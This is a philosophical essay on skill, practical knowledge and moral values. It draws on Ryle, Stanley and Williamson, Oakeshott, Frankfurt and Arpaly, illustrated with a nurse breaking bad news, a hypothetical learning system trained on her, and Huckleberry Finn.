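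They answer the regress partly by denying that every act requires know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not. If a thought about a rule can simply occur to someone, as a fall can simply happen to him, he needs no further rule to have it. The philosopher Carl Ginet had already made a more basic objection in 1975. A person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, using her knowledge that this opens the door, without having to say it to herself or think about it.

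These replies succeed against the claim that using knowledge always requires contemplating it. They are less successful against a later version of the regress, based on work by Brian Weatherson, which concerns performances that are intelligent but not intended. For example, a driver remembers to check her blind spot while reversing. She has used the right knowledge at the right time, which seems intelligent, and so seems to need know-how of its own. Intellectualists can stop the regress by saying that her remembering is only *evidence* of know-how, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age, and that know-how needn't guide it. But if nothing guided the nurse when the right thought came to mind, we might wonder why she deserves more credit than someone who got lucky.

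Stanley and Williamson also have to explain why people can know the fact but be unable to do the thing. If a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells you that you could swim that way too, you now know that it is a way for you to swim. You might still drown if someone threw you in the pool. They reply that you know the fact under the wrong **mode of presentation**, which roughly means you are thinking of it in the wrong way. A man who sees a shabby figure in a mirror may think "he looks shabby" before he realizes that he is looking at himself. He was thinking of the right person, but as a stranger. Similarly, you are thinking of the swimming stroke as something over there, while a swimmer thinks of it practically.

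Critics have found the "practical mode of presentation" obscure. John Koethe suspects that it presupposes the know-how it is supposed to explain. Stanley later explored doing without it by requiring the swimmer to know how she could swim *in her present physical state*. Ephraim Glick replied with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim with the body she now has, but she would still drown.

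Carlotta Pavese has done the most to clarify the idea, by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into basic operations the machine can already carry out. Similarly, a person who thinks of a task practically breaks it into parts she can already perform, combined in ways she can already manage, and so she can perform the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* objects that the regress starts again, because the nurse would have to think of her fact under the *correct* mode, which is something else she could get right or wrong. Whether the objection is fair depends on whether thinking of something practically is something she does or just a state she is in.

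The two sides may be closer than they sound. Ryle did not think that knowing a fact was just storing it. In the 1945 address he says that a man who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley, but can't use it to work out how far apart two other places are, no longer really knows it. In *Knowledge as a Capacity*, Longworth (2025) reads *The Concept of Mind* as treating factual knowledge itself as a capacity to act in the light of what one knows. If so, calling the nurse's skill factual knowledge changes less than it seemed to.

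### What words can pass on

If Stanley and Williamson are right, the nurse knows, of a certain way of talking to this man, that it is a way to tell him kindly. She can even put this into words by telling the student, "This is how you do it," as she pulls up a chair. The student believes this true sentence, but is in the same position as the person beside the pool. So skill could be knowledge of a fact that a sentence can express, even if the sentence is no use to the person who hears it.

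If Ryle is instead right that her skill is not knowledge of a fact, it may still be possible to write down what guides her. Ryle holds that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed. Izaak Walton did this for fishing, Mrs. Beeton for cooking and Aristotle for reasoning. Ryle thinks such principles come after the practice they describe and are mainly useful for teaching beginners. Yet near the end of the same address he writes that experts in mathematics or literary style "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it. The two remarks are consistent if principles can explain a skill without conveying it, as Polanyi's bicycle rule does.

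Ryle also observes that knowing how to behave is different from knowing how to advise. An adviser must be able to abstract, express herself and impress her listener, and a good person may lack all of these abilities. This is enough to explain the nurse's failure with the student. It also suggests that a better adviser who watched the nurse for long enough might be able to write a guide to breaking bad news, as Mrs. Beeton did for cooking.

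Pavese's comparison helps show who could use such a book. A programmer can write a program out in full, and it will still be useless to a machine that can't carry out its basic steps. "Let your voice drop before the worst word" is a basic step for the nurse but not for a student who can't hear his own voice. A learning system would have different basic steps from either of them, so it might be able to use a rule that no student could. Settling the dispute over knowing how, either way, wouldn't tell us whether anyone can write such a book.

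### Forgetting right from wrong

So far the nurse's kindness has been grouped with skills such as playing chess and tying knots, and for some years Ryle grouped moral knowledge with skills too. Dougherty (2020), in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, traces this view to a 1940 essay that distinguishes two ways of knowing a moral rule. A person knows it "academically" if she readily states it when it is relevant, and "operatively" if she regularly acts on it, and feels guilty and resolves to do better when she doesn't. Ryle thought only the second was proper moral knowledge, and he compared it to knowing how to swim. By 1949 he was calling the phrase "moral knowledge" strained. In "On Forgetting the Difference between Right and Wrong" (1958), he argued that moral knowledge exists but is neither information nor skill.

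The essay begins with a man who is asked whether he knows the difference between right and wrong and answers that he learned it once but has forgotten it. Nobody could seriously offer this excuse, and Doyle (2020), in *Remembering what is right*, goes through Ryle's attempts to say why it is ridiculous. Importance doesn't explain it, because we forget plenty of important things. Neither does the fact that we get a lot of practice at telling right from wrong, which would only make forgetting unlikely, not absurd. Nor did Ryle think that moral knowledge is innate or indelible, since people can lose it. But people forget information, and their skills get rusty. If neither can happen to our knowledge of right and wrong, that knowledge must be something other than information or skill.

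Ryle argues that knowing the difference between right and wrong includes caring about it. A tennis coach who teaches a pupil to play may also teach her to enjoy the game, but she can play well without enjoying it. Nobody has learned the difference between right and wrong, though, until they have learned to take certain things seriously, which Ryle calls "an inculcated caring". *'An Inculcated Caring'* (2022), a chapter on Ryle's essay, quotes his explanation of why "forget" is the wrong word for losing this caring. A man whose Latin gets rusty has lost some equipment, but a man who becomes less conscientious is a somewhat changed person.

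Doyle condenses the argument into two premises: moral knowledge necessarily comes with some motivation to act on it, and a person cannot lose knowledge that necessarily comes with motivation by forgetting it. It follows that nobody loses moral knowledge by forgetting. Thomas Aquinas reasoned similarly in the thirteenth century. He says that a person can forget an art or a science completely, because these belong to reason, but that practical wisdom also involves desire, and it is the passions that corrupt it.

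McGrath (2015), in *Forgetting the difference between right and wrong*, rejects Ryle's solution. As Dougherty reports her objection, even if knowing right from wrong includes caring, and people never stop caring by forgetting, it doesn't follow that they can't forget the difference between right and wrong. Caring would be only part of the knowledge, and someone might forget the rest. Similarly, a pianist needs strong hands and a memory of the piece to be ready for a recital. Forgetting doesn't weaken her hands, but she can stop being ready by forgetting the piece.

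Ryle could reply that moral knowledge has no part separate from caring that a person could forget. He finds it odd that someone could tell good poetry from bad while caring no more for one than the other, and he thinks that seeing a wrong and minding it go together in the same way. Tired and depressed people seem to be exceptions. At the end of a bad month, the nurse may see that a patient needs her to sit down, and feel nothing about it. Doyle therefore prefers a weaker version of the first premise. We may call a belief fully moral only if it moves the believer, though she could hold a belief with the same content without being moved. In the same way, we call something a planet only if it orbits a star, though the same lump of rock could exist without one. On this version, people can forget moral truths. They can also be like Doyle's shopper, who reaches for a steak and suddenly recalls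 that eating meat is wrong, but recalls no reason to think so and feels nothing about it.

McGrath's own view is more radical. In *Moral Knowledge* (2019), she maintains that people can lose moral knowledge in the same ways as any other knowledge, including by forgetting it. On her account, it is absurd to announce that you have forgotten it, but you can still forget it, just as people are often asleep even though "I am asleep" is an absurd thing to tell anyone. Her view is easiest to believe about particular judgments. After one painful afternoon, the nurse may have concluded that it is wrong to make a patient's child translate the diagnosis. She might lose that thought after ten years on a ward where nobody needs a translator, and it is hard to call that anything but forgetting.

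McGrath also denies that people must be able to justify a moral belief to know that it is true. In *Moral Knowledge*, a review of the book, Ceri (2023) objects that McGrath assumes without argument that moral knowledge has to meet the same standards as other knowledge. If the assumption is correct, the nurse's poor answer to the student is no reason to doubt that she knows what she ought to do.

McGrath's objection seems right, and it defeats Ryle's argument that moral knowledge must be a third kind of knowledge because forgetting it would be odd. It doesn't affect his tennis example. People can be highly skilled at something they don't care about, and this distinguishes skill from goodness even if moral knowledge is as easy to forget as a telephone number.

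The idea of rust is still useful in the nurse's case. Suppose she comes back to the ward after ten years in a marketing job. She would probably be rusty in ordinary ways, pausing for too long or too briefly and missing things in patients' faces. It would be strange to say that she was rusty at minding whether patients suffer. But suppose the doctor's "let's wait and see", which used to strike her as a lie, now sounds like sensible phrasing. We could call that rust, but it seems more natural to say that *she* has changed. If so, some of what she notices belongs with what she cares about and not with her technique. That gives some support to the premise that a person's values consist partly in her responses to situations.

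### Mistakes on purpose

Aristotle distinguished skill from virtue in another way. In the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that in a craft, a person who makes mistakes on purpose is better than one who makes them by accident, but that the reverse is true of practical wisdom and the virtues. A grammarian who writes a bad sentence to amuse his pupils is still a good grammarian, but a man who is unjust on purpose is more unjust than one who acts unjustly by mistake.

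The nurse might act out a dreadful conversation to teach the student, blurting out the diagnosis with one hand on the door. She would need skill to know exactly which mistakes to make. If she did the same to a real patient because he had been rude to her, it would take just as much skill, but nobody would count it as kindness. She could use her ability to read faces to hurt him as well as to comfort him. This supports Ryle's later view, since the same nurse can use her skill with or without caring.

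Several philosophers have nevertheless defended the view that virtue is a skill, or very like one. The best known is Julia Annas, who in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) compares the virtues to skills such as playing the piano. Her learner begins by copying a teacher but must want to do more than copy. She has to understand the teacher's reasons and then keep improving on her own. This account fits Ryle's distinction between drill and training rather well, but it fits the nurse less well because Annas expects an expert to be able to explain what she is doing. By that standard, the nurse either could explain more than she told the student or is still learning.

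A defender of the comparison can answer Aristotle by drawing on the Stoics. A grammarian can sensibly make a deliberate mistake for a purpose outside grammar, such as amusing his pupils. The Stoics thought of virtue as skill in living one's whole life, and no purpose lies outside one's whole life that could make it sensible to live badly. So the difference between virtue and other skills may be how much the skill covers. But this reply works only for someone who already wants to live well. The spiteful nurse understands what kindness would require and doesn't want to do it, and more skill won't make her want to. Annas herself treats virtue as involving a commitment to what is good, which piano playing doesn't need. Dougherty thinks the whole debate keeps running into this problem and has not moved much beyond Ryle.

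He suggests that caring might itself be a skill, a way out that defenders of the skill view have yet to consider. The philosopher John Haugeland moved toward this view by treating a certain kind of deep commitment as a skill. People can get better at some things that go with caring, such as paying attention or keeping their temper. But a skilled person can usually choose not to use her skill for a day without losing any of it. If someone could decide to stop caring about her patients for the day, and felt no pull to keep caring, we would doubt that she had cared about them before.

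In his last essay on the subject (1972), Ryle describes how people learn to care. He recalls that our parents reprimanded some kinds of conduct in quite a different tone from the one they used for forgetfulness and blunders. Children learn from this difference, but only if it is genuine. A parent who feigns indignation to improve the child sets an example of pretending. Ryle concludes, a little uneasily in Dougherty's reading, that such learning makes someone a certain sort of person, and that they come to know anything only as a result.

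### A copy of the nurse

Suppose a hospital trains a system on recordings of the nurse until it breaks bad news as well as she does, even to patients quite unlike those recorded. Ryle's tests would then give us reason to say that it had acquired her skill, or at least something that does the same job for the patient. It would also have acquired part of her values. If it waits where she would wait and avoids remarks that would sound like lies to her, it contains a great deal of detail about what honesty and kindness require by her standards, much of which she could never have listed.

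Copying the nurse's performance would not make the system care as she does. Whether this matters depends on what the hospital wants the system for. If the task is to predict what she would do or approve of, the system doesn't need to care about patients, just as a biographer can understand a general's love of glory without sharing it. But it does need to represent what she cares about, which a copy of her performance may get wrong. Suppose another nurse has the same bedside manner because her promotion depends on patients' ratings. Recordings of the two women at work could be indistinguishable, and a system trained on either would behave identically. Then the hospital stops collecting ratings and asks for shorter conversations. The first nurse argues with her manager, stays late and feels ashamed when she has to rush someone. The second is glad to get home on time. The copied performance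 doesn't determine which of them the system should now resemble.

The difference between the two nurses may still be observable. In 1940, Ryle included guilt and the resolve to do better among his tests for whether someone really knows a moral rule, and both leave traces, though people can fake them. Another test is whether the nurse would endorse her reactions on reflection. The hospital could also learn something from how she corrects the student, if it keeps recording after the patient has left. If she uses one tone for a clumsy sentence and another for a lie, the recordings will contain evidence of which failures she regards as wrongs.

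## Oakeshott on practical knowledge and moral habit

If the hospital keeps recording the nurse after the patient has left, somebody will eventually want to write down what the recordings show, so that new staff have something to read. The designers of a learning system may also want principles to check it against. In the years after the Second World War, Michael Oakeshott (1901–1990), a philosopher who taught politics at the London School of Economics, explained what such a document leaves out. He was mostly criticizing politicians and planners, but in one essay he applied the argument to morals.

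### The cookery book

Oakeshott (1947), in *Rationalism in Politics*, holds that every human activity involves two sorts of knowledge. **Technical knowledge** is what people can state precisely as rules or directions. The Highway Code contains part of the technique of driving on English roads, and a cookery book contains the technique of cookery. **Practical knowledge** exists only in use, and nobody can state it as rules. A good cook has both, and the two never occur separately.

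You can learn a technique from a book or a correspondence course, but practical knowledge takes something like an apprenticeship, in which a pupil spends a long time with someone who is always practising the activity. A pianist picks up artistry this way along with technique, and a scientist comes to sense when his technique is leading him astray. Often the pupil can't say what he has picked up. Oakeshott doesn't think there is anything esoteric about this, since people share practical knowledge all the time. McIntyre, in *The Critique of Scientism*, adds that for Oakeshott, as for Ryle, such knowledge belongs to individuals who learn from other individuals, not to a collective mind.

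Oakeshott holds that a doctor needs practical knowledge for diagnosis as well as for bedside manner. He also denies that the distinction between technique and practical knowledge matches the one between means and ends. If he is right, the nurse relies on practical knowledge, and not only on rules, to decide whether to tell the man today, as well as to tell him tactfully.

However, Oakeshott counts knowledge as technical if somebody *could* formulate it, even if nobody has and doing so would take unusual insight. We therefore can't infer from the nurse's silence which kind she has. If somebody noticed her habit of looking for a second chair, it would turn out to be technical. Practical knowledge is by definition impossible to write down, but the definition doesn't settle how much of her knowledge is practical. Oakeshott thinks practical knowledge matters especially in arts that deal with people,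 such as medicine and diplomacy, but he supports this with examples rather than a proof.

Oakeshott uses **Rationalism** to mean the belief that only technical knowledge is really knowledge. Part of its appeal is that a technique looks complete. Someone learning a new game, for example, seems to start out knowing nothing and finish knowing all the rules. Oakeshott replies that nobody learns even a game from nothing. Someone who knows one game will learn another quickly, while someone who had never come across a rule of any kind would find it very hard to learn a game.

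Oakeshott developed the cookery book example further in "Political Education", his inaugural lecture of 1951, which Preston King (1977) included in *The Study of Politics*. He says a man who knows nothing about cooking could not begin with just some ingredients and a cookery book, because the book makes sense only to people who already know roughly what to expect from it. The book is "the stepchild, not the parent" of the activity, since somebody who could already cook wrote down part of what he knew. Oakeshott calls a text of this kind an **abridgment**. He thinks the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 abridged rights that the English had built up over centuries of managing their affairs. He also sees John Locke's *Second Treatise* as a postscript to English habits, though American and French readers treated it as a preface to political action.

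Oakeshott makes one claim about how people use rules and another about where rules come from. The first, that rules do not help someone with no practice at all, seems true and is close to the conclusion of Ryle's regress. The second supports his argument less than he wants. He admits that people sometimes abstract a political doctrine from a different activity, such as war or industry, and he complains that such doctrines fit politics badly. Given that admission, he is claiming only that every rule came from somebody's experience of something, which is hard to deny and is no objection to the rule. A hospital, for example, might borrow a checklist from aviation and find that it works.

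Oakeshott grants that an abridgment gives a practice a sharp outline, which helps people transplant it to a place where nobody has grown up with it. The alternative, sending the workmen along with their tools, is slow and costly. But he worries that people then assume whatever the abridgment omits was unimportant, and because the abridgment is never enough by itself, they fill it out with experience from some other activity. A learning system that had only the nurse's principles might similarly fill them out with the manners of customer service.

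### Habits and ideals

In "The Tower of Babel" (1948), Oakeshott contrasts two forms of moral life. In the first, which he calls **a habit of affection and behavior**, people respond to a situation as they grew up responding, without consulting a rule. In the second, they consciously apply moral rules or, more ambitiously, pursue moral ideals. Laursen (2013) reconstructs the contrast in detail in *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the Paradoxes of Anti-Moralism*.

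People learn moral habits as they learn their native language, by living among others who already have them. A morality of ideals takes more schooling. According to *Rationalism in D&D (II)* (2013), a blog post that applies the essay to role-playing games, people must learn what the ideals are, then how to handle them in argument, then how to apply them to real situations. Those who finish this training always know what they are doing and why.

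Oakeshott argues that habits change constantly, as a language does, through small shifts that nobody plans. Ideals are harder to change, because people who think they have found the right principle see no reason to give it up and tend to regard variety as error. This reverses the usual view that custom is rigid and critical thought keeps a society flexible.

A morality of habit without reflection can decay into superstition. Staff on a ward might go on drawing the curtains before giving bad news long after anyone remembers why, even when it terrifies the patients. The pursuit of ideals fails through excess. Oakeshott writes that "every moral ideal is potentially an obsession", and that people eager for justice come to forget charity. A society that lives by ideals is also certain what to think but erratic in what it does. He is more lenient toward individuals who chase perfection, because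 a forgiving society can support them if they fail, whereas a society that has discarded its customs has nothing to fall back on.

Oakeshott doesn't think anyone lives wholly in either way. *オークショット「バベルの塔」*, a series of Japanese blog posts on the essay, quotes his statement that the self-conscious pursuit of ideals is an "ideal extreme" and could not be a morality by itself. He wants habit to lead by producing conduct and reflection to criticize it, but he thinks reflection leads in the modern West.

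The posts also discuss Oakeshott's comparison of conduct with poetry. He says that a poet doesn't know what he wants to say until he has said it, and is still finding out when he revises. He thinks moral ideals likewise come out of what people do, and that people later express them, partially and abstractly, when they reflect. On this view, the nurse and her interviewer would have to compose a list of her principles together, because she doesn't have one in her head that the interviewer could copy out.

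### A list for the nurse

Suppose they do, and after several evenings they agree on this:

1. Tell patients the truth about their illness.
2. Spare them suffering that does no good.
3. Let patients decide how much to hear.
4. Don't leave anyone alone with bad news.

The list is fair, and the nurse recognizes herself in it. Each principle condenses what she did on many afternoons. The fourth, for example, comes from her texts to the chaplain and from the Tuesday when she waited for a woman's daughter to arrive.

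On that Tuesday the first principle favored telling the woman at once, and the fourth favored waiting. The hospital could record what the nurse did by ranking the fourth above the first. But then a man whose only son can't come for three weeks might wait three weeks for his diagnosis, which would appall the nurse. The opposite ranking gives the wrong answer for Tuesday. An exception ("wait if family will arrive within a day") handles both cases, but another woman, whose daughter is due that evening, might ask at noon whether she is dying. The third principle seems to require an answer, but some people who ask this want to know and others want to hear "no", and the nurse would look at the woman to decide which she wanted.

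Numerical weights have the same problem. Suppose honesty has a weight of 3 and company a weight of 2. If waiting until evening loses one unit of honesty and gains two units of company, the gain outweighs the loss by 4 to 3. If the woman already suspects the truth, so that every evasive hour misleads her further, waiting might lose two units of honesty, and the loss then outweighs the gain by 6 to 4. The weights are the same in both cases, but the estimate of how much honesty is lost by making this woman wait has changed, and the list doesn't contain what the nurse uses to make that estimate.

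Justice and charity, Oakeshott's own pair, would conflict as soon as the hospital added a fifth principle, that every patient should get a fair share of the nurse's time. Giving another half hour to a patient who needs it would be kind but could be unfair to the four people waiting. The nurse manages this conflict every day, sometimes badly, and a new employee who had only the list of principles would not know how.

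This shows that a short list leaves out the knowledge that settles conflicts between its items, but not that a long list must. Four hundred principles with their exceptions might settle nearly every case the nurse meets, even if somebody still had to interpret them. Oakeshott's warning that people mistake an abridgment for the whole practice seems more useful. A manager who took the four principles for the whole of good practice would mark the nurse down for breaking the first one on Tuesday.

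She could also learn something from the list that more practice at the bedside might never have revealed. If the charts showed that she departs from its first principle mostly with patients who speak poor English, she would probably be horrified.

### Oakeshott's complaint about Hayek

A rule that the hospital should always leave such decisions to the nurse, because of her unwritten knowledge, would resemble Hayek's case for the man on the spot. Oakeshott criticized Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), which attacked central planning as a threat to freedom. He thought the book was significant mainly because it offered a doctrine, whatever the doctrine's merits. "A plan to resist all planning may be better than its opposite", he wrote, but he thought it belonged to the same style of politics. The National Interest's *A Skeptical Conservative* applies the remark to Margaret Thatcher, whose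 campaign to convert her party to free-market ideology was, on its account, just what Oakeshott condemned.

This style means choosing a principle in advance and deriving decisions from it. Whether the principle is equality or individual freedom, the reasoning does not begin with how the society already manages its affairs. VoegelinView's *Hayek and Oakeshott on Rationalism* shows that Hayek later strengthened the complaint. In the 1970s he wrote that people can preserve freedom only by treating it as a supreme principle, never to be sacrificed for particular advantages, and he also designed a model constitution. The essay traces the disagreement to what each man meant by reason. Hayek equated reason with abstract thought, so he described useful habits and institutions as "nonrational". Oakeshott thought that skilled habit was already a form of knowledge, and in his view Hayek had conceded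 the Rationalist's main point.

Oakeshott's complaint describes Hayek fairly, but it is weaker as a criticism because there can be good reasons to follow a fixed rule. Officials who judge each proposed plan on its merits may always find some reason to approve the one in front of them. Oakeshott's point does apply to the hospital, though. If the hospital resolved never to override an experienced nurse, it would be adding another principle to the list, and somebody would still have to judge who counts as experienced and what to do about an experienced nurse who is cruel.

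One can turn the complaint against Oakeshott, since "let habit lead and let reflection follow" sounds like a doctrine too. Colin Falck, who reviewed Oakeshott's collected essays in New Left Review, remarked that Oakeshott denied offering a conservative philosophy, and that such a philosophy might count as rationalism by his own broad definition. A reviewer in The Spectator (1962) defended him, arguing that he often seems to advocate a kind of politics when he is only describing it. King finds him more normative than he was willing to admit. This seems right, since Oakeshott is criticizing the pursuit of moral ideals when he calls it an idolatry.

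### Inherited prejudice

Falck admired the book as a serious philosophical defense of traditional ways of life, but thought Oakeshott had mixed the philosophy with conservative prejudice, including a dislike of the half-educated and of most kinds of change. The 1947 essay supports this criticism. In it, Oakeshott lists votes for women and the Beveridge Report, which became the basis of the British welfare state, among the products of Rationalism. The theory that practical knowledge can't be fully written down doesn't by itself cast doubt on votes for women, so he must have had other reasons for including them.

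Oakeshott could answer that he always allowed for traditions to change. A tradition contains **intimations**, directions in which it already points but has not yet gone. In "Political Education" he accepts women's suffrage on this ground. Women already had most of the other rights and standing of citizens, so denying them the vote was incoherent. He thinks this was the only good argument for the reform and that appeals to natural right were irrelevant. Laursen adds that Oakeshott also called the Christian morality of ideals, which dominated the West for most of its history, untrustworthy. This criticism suggests that he wasn't only trying to protect whatever he had inherited.

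The reply works where a society's practices conflict with one another. Suppose the nurse's ward has always told husbands about a diagnosis before their wives, even when the wife is the patient. A reformer can point out that the same ward asks every woman for her own consent to surgery. But a ward that left wives out of everything would be consistent, and its critics would have nothing inside the practice to appeal to. Hayek made a related complaint, that conservatives can slow a society down but can't offer it another direction, and VoegelinView takes this to raise the question of whether intimations could excuse a fundamentally unjust regime.

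### Two coherent wards

The political theorist Neal Wood asked how a tradition can serve as a standard if it is always changing, and how we can tell what belongs to it. Oakeshott's comparison with language suggests an answer, since English speakers can recognize a mistake even though English is always changing. But nobody can use the rules of English to show that English is better than Portuguese, and Oakeshott's critics think he likewise leaves us unable to show that one moral tradition is better than another.

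Mead, in *The Importance of Michael Oakeshott for Polanyian Studies*, says that for Oakeshott values are essentially relative, the circumstantial prejudices of a tradition. This reading calls for some caution, because Mead also says that Oakeshott never, to his knowledge, treats any part of our knowledge as unspecifiable, which is hard to reconcile with the 1947 definition of practical knowledge. Mark Mitchell made the charge of relativism more precisely, arguing that Oakeshott's only test of truth is coherence, meaning how well a judgment fits with everything else a person accepts. Polanyi had pointed out that coherence can stabilize a false view as easily as a true one. Mitchell later decided that his objection missed the point, because he had faulted Oakeshott for not providing a standpoint outside all traditions when Oakeshott denies that any such standpoint exists.

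Jon Fennell, who recounts this exchange, goes further and argues that Oakeshott is no more a relativist than Polanyi was. For Oakeshott, we don't choose what coheres, and we call a judgment objective when the rest of our experience obliges us to accept it. This is a good answer to the charge that he lets people believe what they like. It helps less when two hospital wards each have a settled, coherent practice, and one tells patients everything at once while the other spreads the news over several days. A learning system could model both practices without deciding between them, but to advise a new hospital it would need a reason to prefer one. The only reason Oakeshott offers is that one practice fits better with how that hospital already behaves.

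### When a rule becomes a habit

*オークショット「バベルの塔」* quotes a 1932 passage in which John Dewey says that the difference between customary and reflective morality is relative. In Dewey's view, some reflection had entered even the most customary systems, and much modern conduct still just follows social usage. Oakeshott agrees that every real morality is mixed, so he and Dewey differ mainly over the proportions, and Oakeshott gives no way of measuring them.

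Written principles have also changed people's habits, which is harder for Oakeshott to explain. Americans used the *Second Treatise* to justify breaking with England, however much it owed to English custom. Doctors once commonly hid cancer diagnoses from their patients. Written codes of consent and patients' rights probably helped end the practice, though better treatments and the fear of lawsuits must have helped too.

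According to Contemporary Thinkers, Oakeshott replies in his essay "Rational Conduct" that even the most ardent reformers rely on a tradition. The people who wrote the codes were presumably used to treating adults as entitled to run their own lives, and they extended this to the sickroom. That is plausible, but it gives reflection a larger role than criticism, the role Oakeshott assigned to it, because someone had to take a principle from one practice and press it on another whose members resisted it. The nurse's hatred of deceiving patients, which now looks like pure habit, may also have begun as a colleague's instruction.

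## When a habit or an immediate reaction counts as a value

The nurse hates deceiving patients, and she clears her throat before every difficult sentence. She does both without thinking and has never explained either. The hospital's recordings would show many instances of both. Yet her hatred of deception looks like one of her values, while the throat-clearing is obviously a tic. If a person's values consist partly of skills, habits and situated responses, then only some of these can count. We can't tell which from Oakeshott's defense of habit, because a ward can have a habit of withholding the truth from patients' wives as well as a habit of honesty.

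Philosophers have suggested at least three ways to tell when a habit or an immediate reaction counts as a value. Each needs some adapting, because Harry Frankfurt was writing about free will, Nomy Arpaly about praise and blame, and Erik Rietveld about skilled action. It helps to try them all on the same people, including the nurse with her tact, a smoker who craves cigarettes and hates the craving, and a manager who sincerely regards a certain ethnic group as equal to his own but tends to feel, within seconds of meeting applicants from it, that they won't fit in.

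The last is Huckleberry Finn, who in Mark Twain's novel travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) examines the moment when Huck decides to turn Jim in. Huck has never questioned that people can own slaves, so he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. As he paddles off to report Jim, Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says "white". Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong out of weakness.

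### Wanting to be moved

Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* sets out the definitions that Frankfurt's 1971 proposal depends on. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as light a cigarette, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that actually produces her action. A **second-order volition** is a wish that a particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand it, but doesn't want it to make him take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in its favor.

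Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. Course notes from Pomona College explain that a wanton can have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. An unwilling addict does care, and Frankfurt thinks he can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moves him to take the drug. Applied to values, this distinction gives an **endorsement test**, under which a reaction counts as part of a person's values only if, on reflection, she wants it to move her.

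According to In Due Course's *Charles Taylor*, the philosopher admired this account but thought it was incomplete. He added to it in a 1976 paper, which *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* identifies as the first use of the phrase **strong evaluation**. A person evaluates strongly when she judges a desire by its worth, as admirable or base, and not just by how well it fits with her other desires. The smoker is only weighing one desire against another if he wants to quit just to save money for a holiday, but he is making a strong evaluation if he thinks it degrading to need a cigarette before he can play with his children. Under Taylor's stricter test, a reaction counts as a value only if the person wants it to move her because she thinks it worthier than the alternatives.

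The smoker's craving fails both versions, which seems right. The manager's reaction fails too, but only after somebody shows him his hiring record, because until then he has neither accepted nor rejected the reaction.

People can endorse something by pointing at it, even if they can't describe it. If the nurse watches a recording of herself with the frightened man and thinks "yes, like that", she has accepted her way of responding to him, though she can't describe it. However, she can knowingly accept only what she notices, so approving the recording doesn't commit her to a habit in it that she would disown if someone pointed it out.

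Huck's reluctance to betray Jim clearly fails this test, because he wants his conscience to move him and is ashamed when it doesn't. The test implies that he values Miss Watson's property and that his concern for Jim is something that happens to him, like the smoker's craving. Few readers of the novel would accept that. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson raised the more general objection that second-order volitions are themselves desires, and it isn't clear why they should have more authority than the desires they are about. The objection is persuasive in Huck's case, because he took the principle he endorses ready-made from his neighbors, while his reluctance grew out of his own time with Jim.

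Still, we can't always trust the feeling over the principle. Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler praised S.S. men for carrying out mass murder while keeping their human sympathies, and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a divided mind. He too seems to have felt sympathy and thought it his duty to override it. It would be odd to conclude from his symptoms that he valued his victims. If Huck's sickness reveals a value and Himmler's doesn't, the difference can't be endorsement, since neither endorsed his sympathy.

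### Responding to reasons without recognizing them

Bennett treats Huck's sympathy as a feeling, distinct from any judgment about what Huck ought to do. He observes that every reason Huck can think of favors turning Jim in. The only things weighing against it are that Huck goes slow, feels sick and can't get the words out.

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) reads Huck differently. On the raft, Huck keeps noticing things that show Jim to be a person much like himself, with the same language and superstitions. He never reflects on this, but it changes how he acts, and he surprises himself by apologizing to Jim. When he gets the chance to betray Jim, he holds back largely because Jim is a person, which is also why betraying him would be wrong. Arpaly concludes that Huck is "a good boy with imperfect knowledge".

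Arpaly holds that a person is praiseworthy for doing the right thing if she does it for the reasons that make it right. Other things being equal, she is more praiseworthy the stronger the moral concern behind her action. Moral concern here means concern for what actually matters morally, whatever the person believes about it. Adapted to values, this criterion becomes a **reasons test**: a reaction belongs to a person's values if it responds to good reasons out of real concern, whether or not she recognizes them as reasons.

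Arpaly uses an invented extremist, Ron, to show why wanting to do right isn't enough. Ron would like to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he believes killing a fellow Jew is wrong, though killing in general isn't. He does the right thing because he thinks it is right, but Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

The strength of concern matters because people can respond to a good reason very weakly. Joseph Goebbels recorded attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he regarded as weakness of will and easily overcame. Arpaly supposes that one evening he was too tired to resist his compassion and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. He would deserve hardly any praise for this, because he acted on his compassion only out of fatigue, while Huck needs no fatigue to help Jim. Similarly, any sympathy behind Himmler's nausea was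 too weak to stop the murders.

Arpaly denies that concern is a kind of endorsement. A woman may care deeply about a man although she thinks she shouldn't, or without noticing that she does. Arpaly suggests three fallible signs of concern. People who care about something have strong feelings about how it fares, notice things relevant to it that others miss, and are hard to deter from acting for its sake. Single actions are weaker evidence, because a corrupt lawyer may return your book sooner than an activist who has devoted her life to global justice.

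The smoker's craving fails the reasons test because it responds to a lack of nicotine rather than to anything that makes smoking a good idea. The manager's reaction fails because an applicant's ethnicity is no reason to reject her. The nurse's tact passes when she is responding to fear or loneliness. Huck passes if Arpaly has read him correctly and fails if Bennett has, though both readings fit what he does on the raft. The rest of the novel doesn't settle the matter. In the last chapters, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's needlessly elaborate plan to free Jim, which leaves Jim locked up for weeks with rats and snakes.

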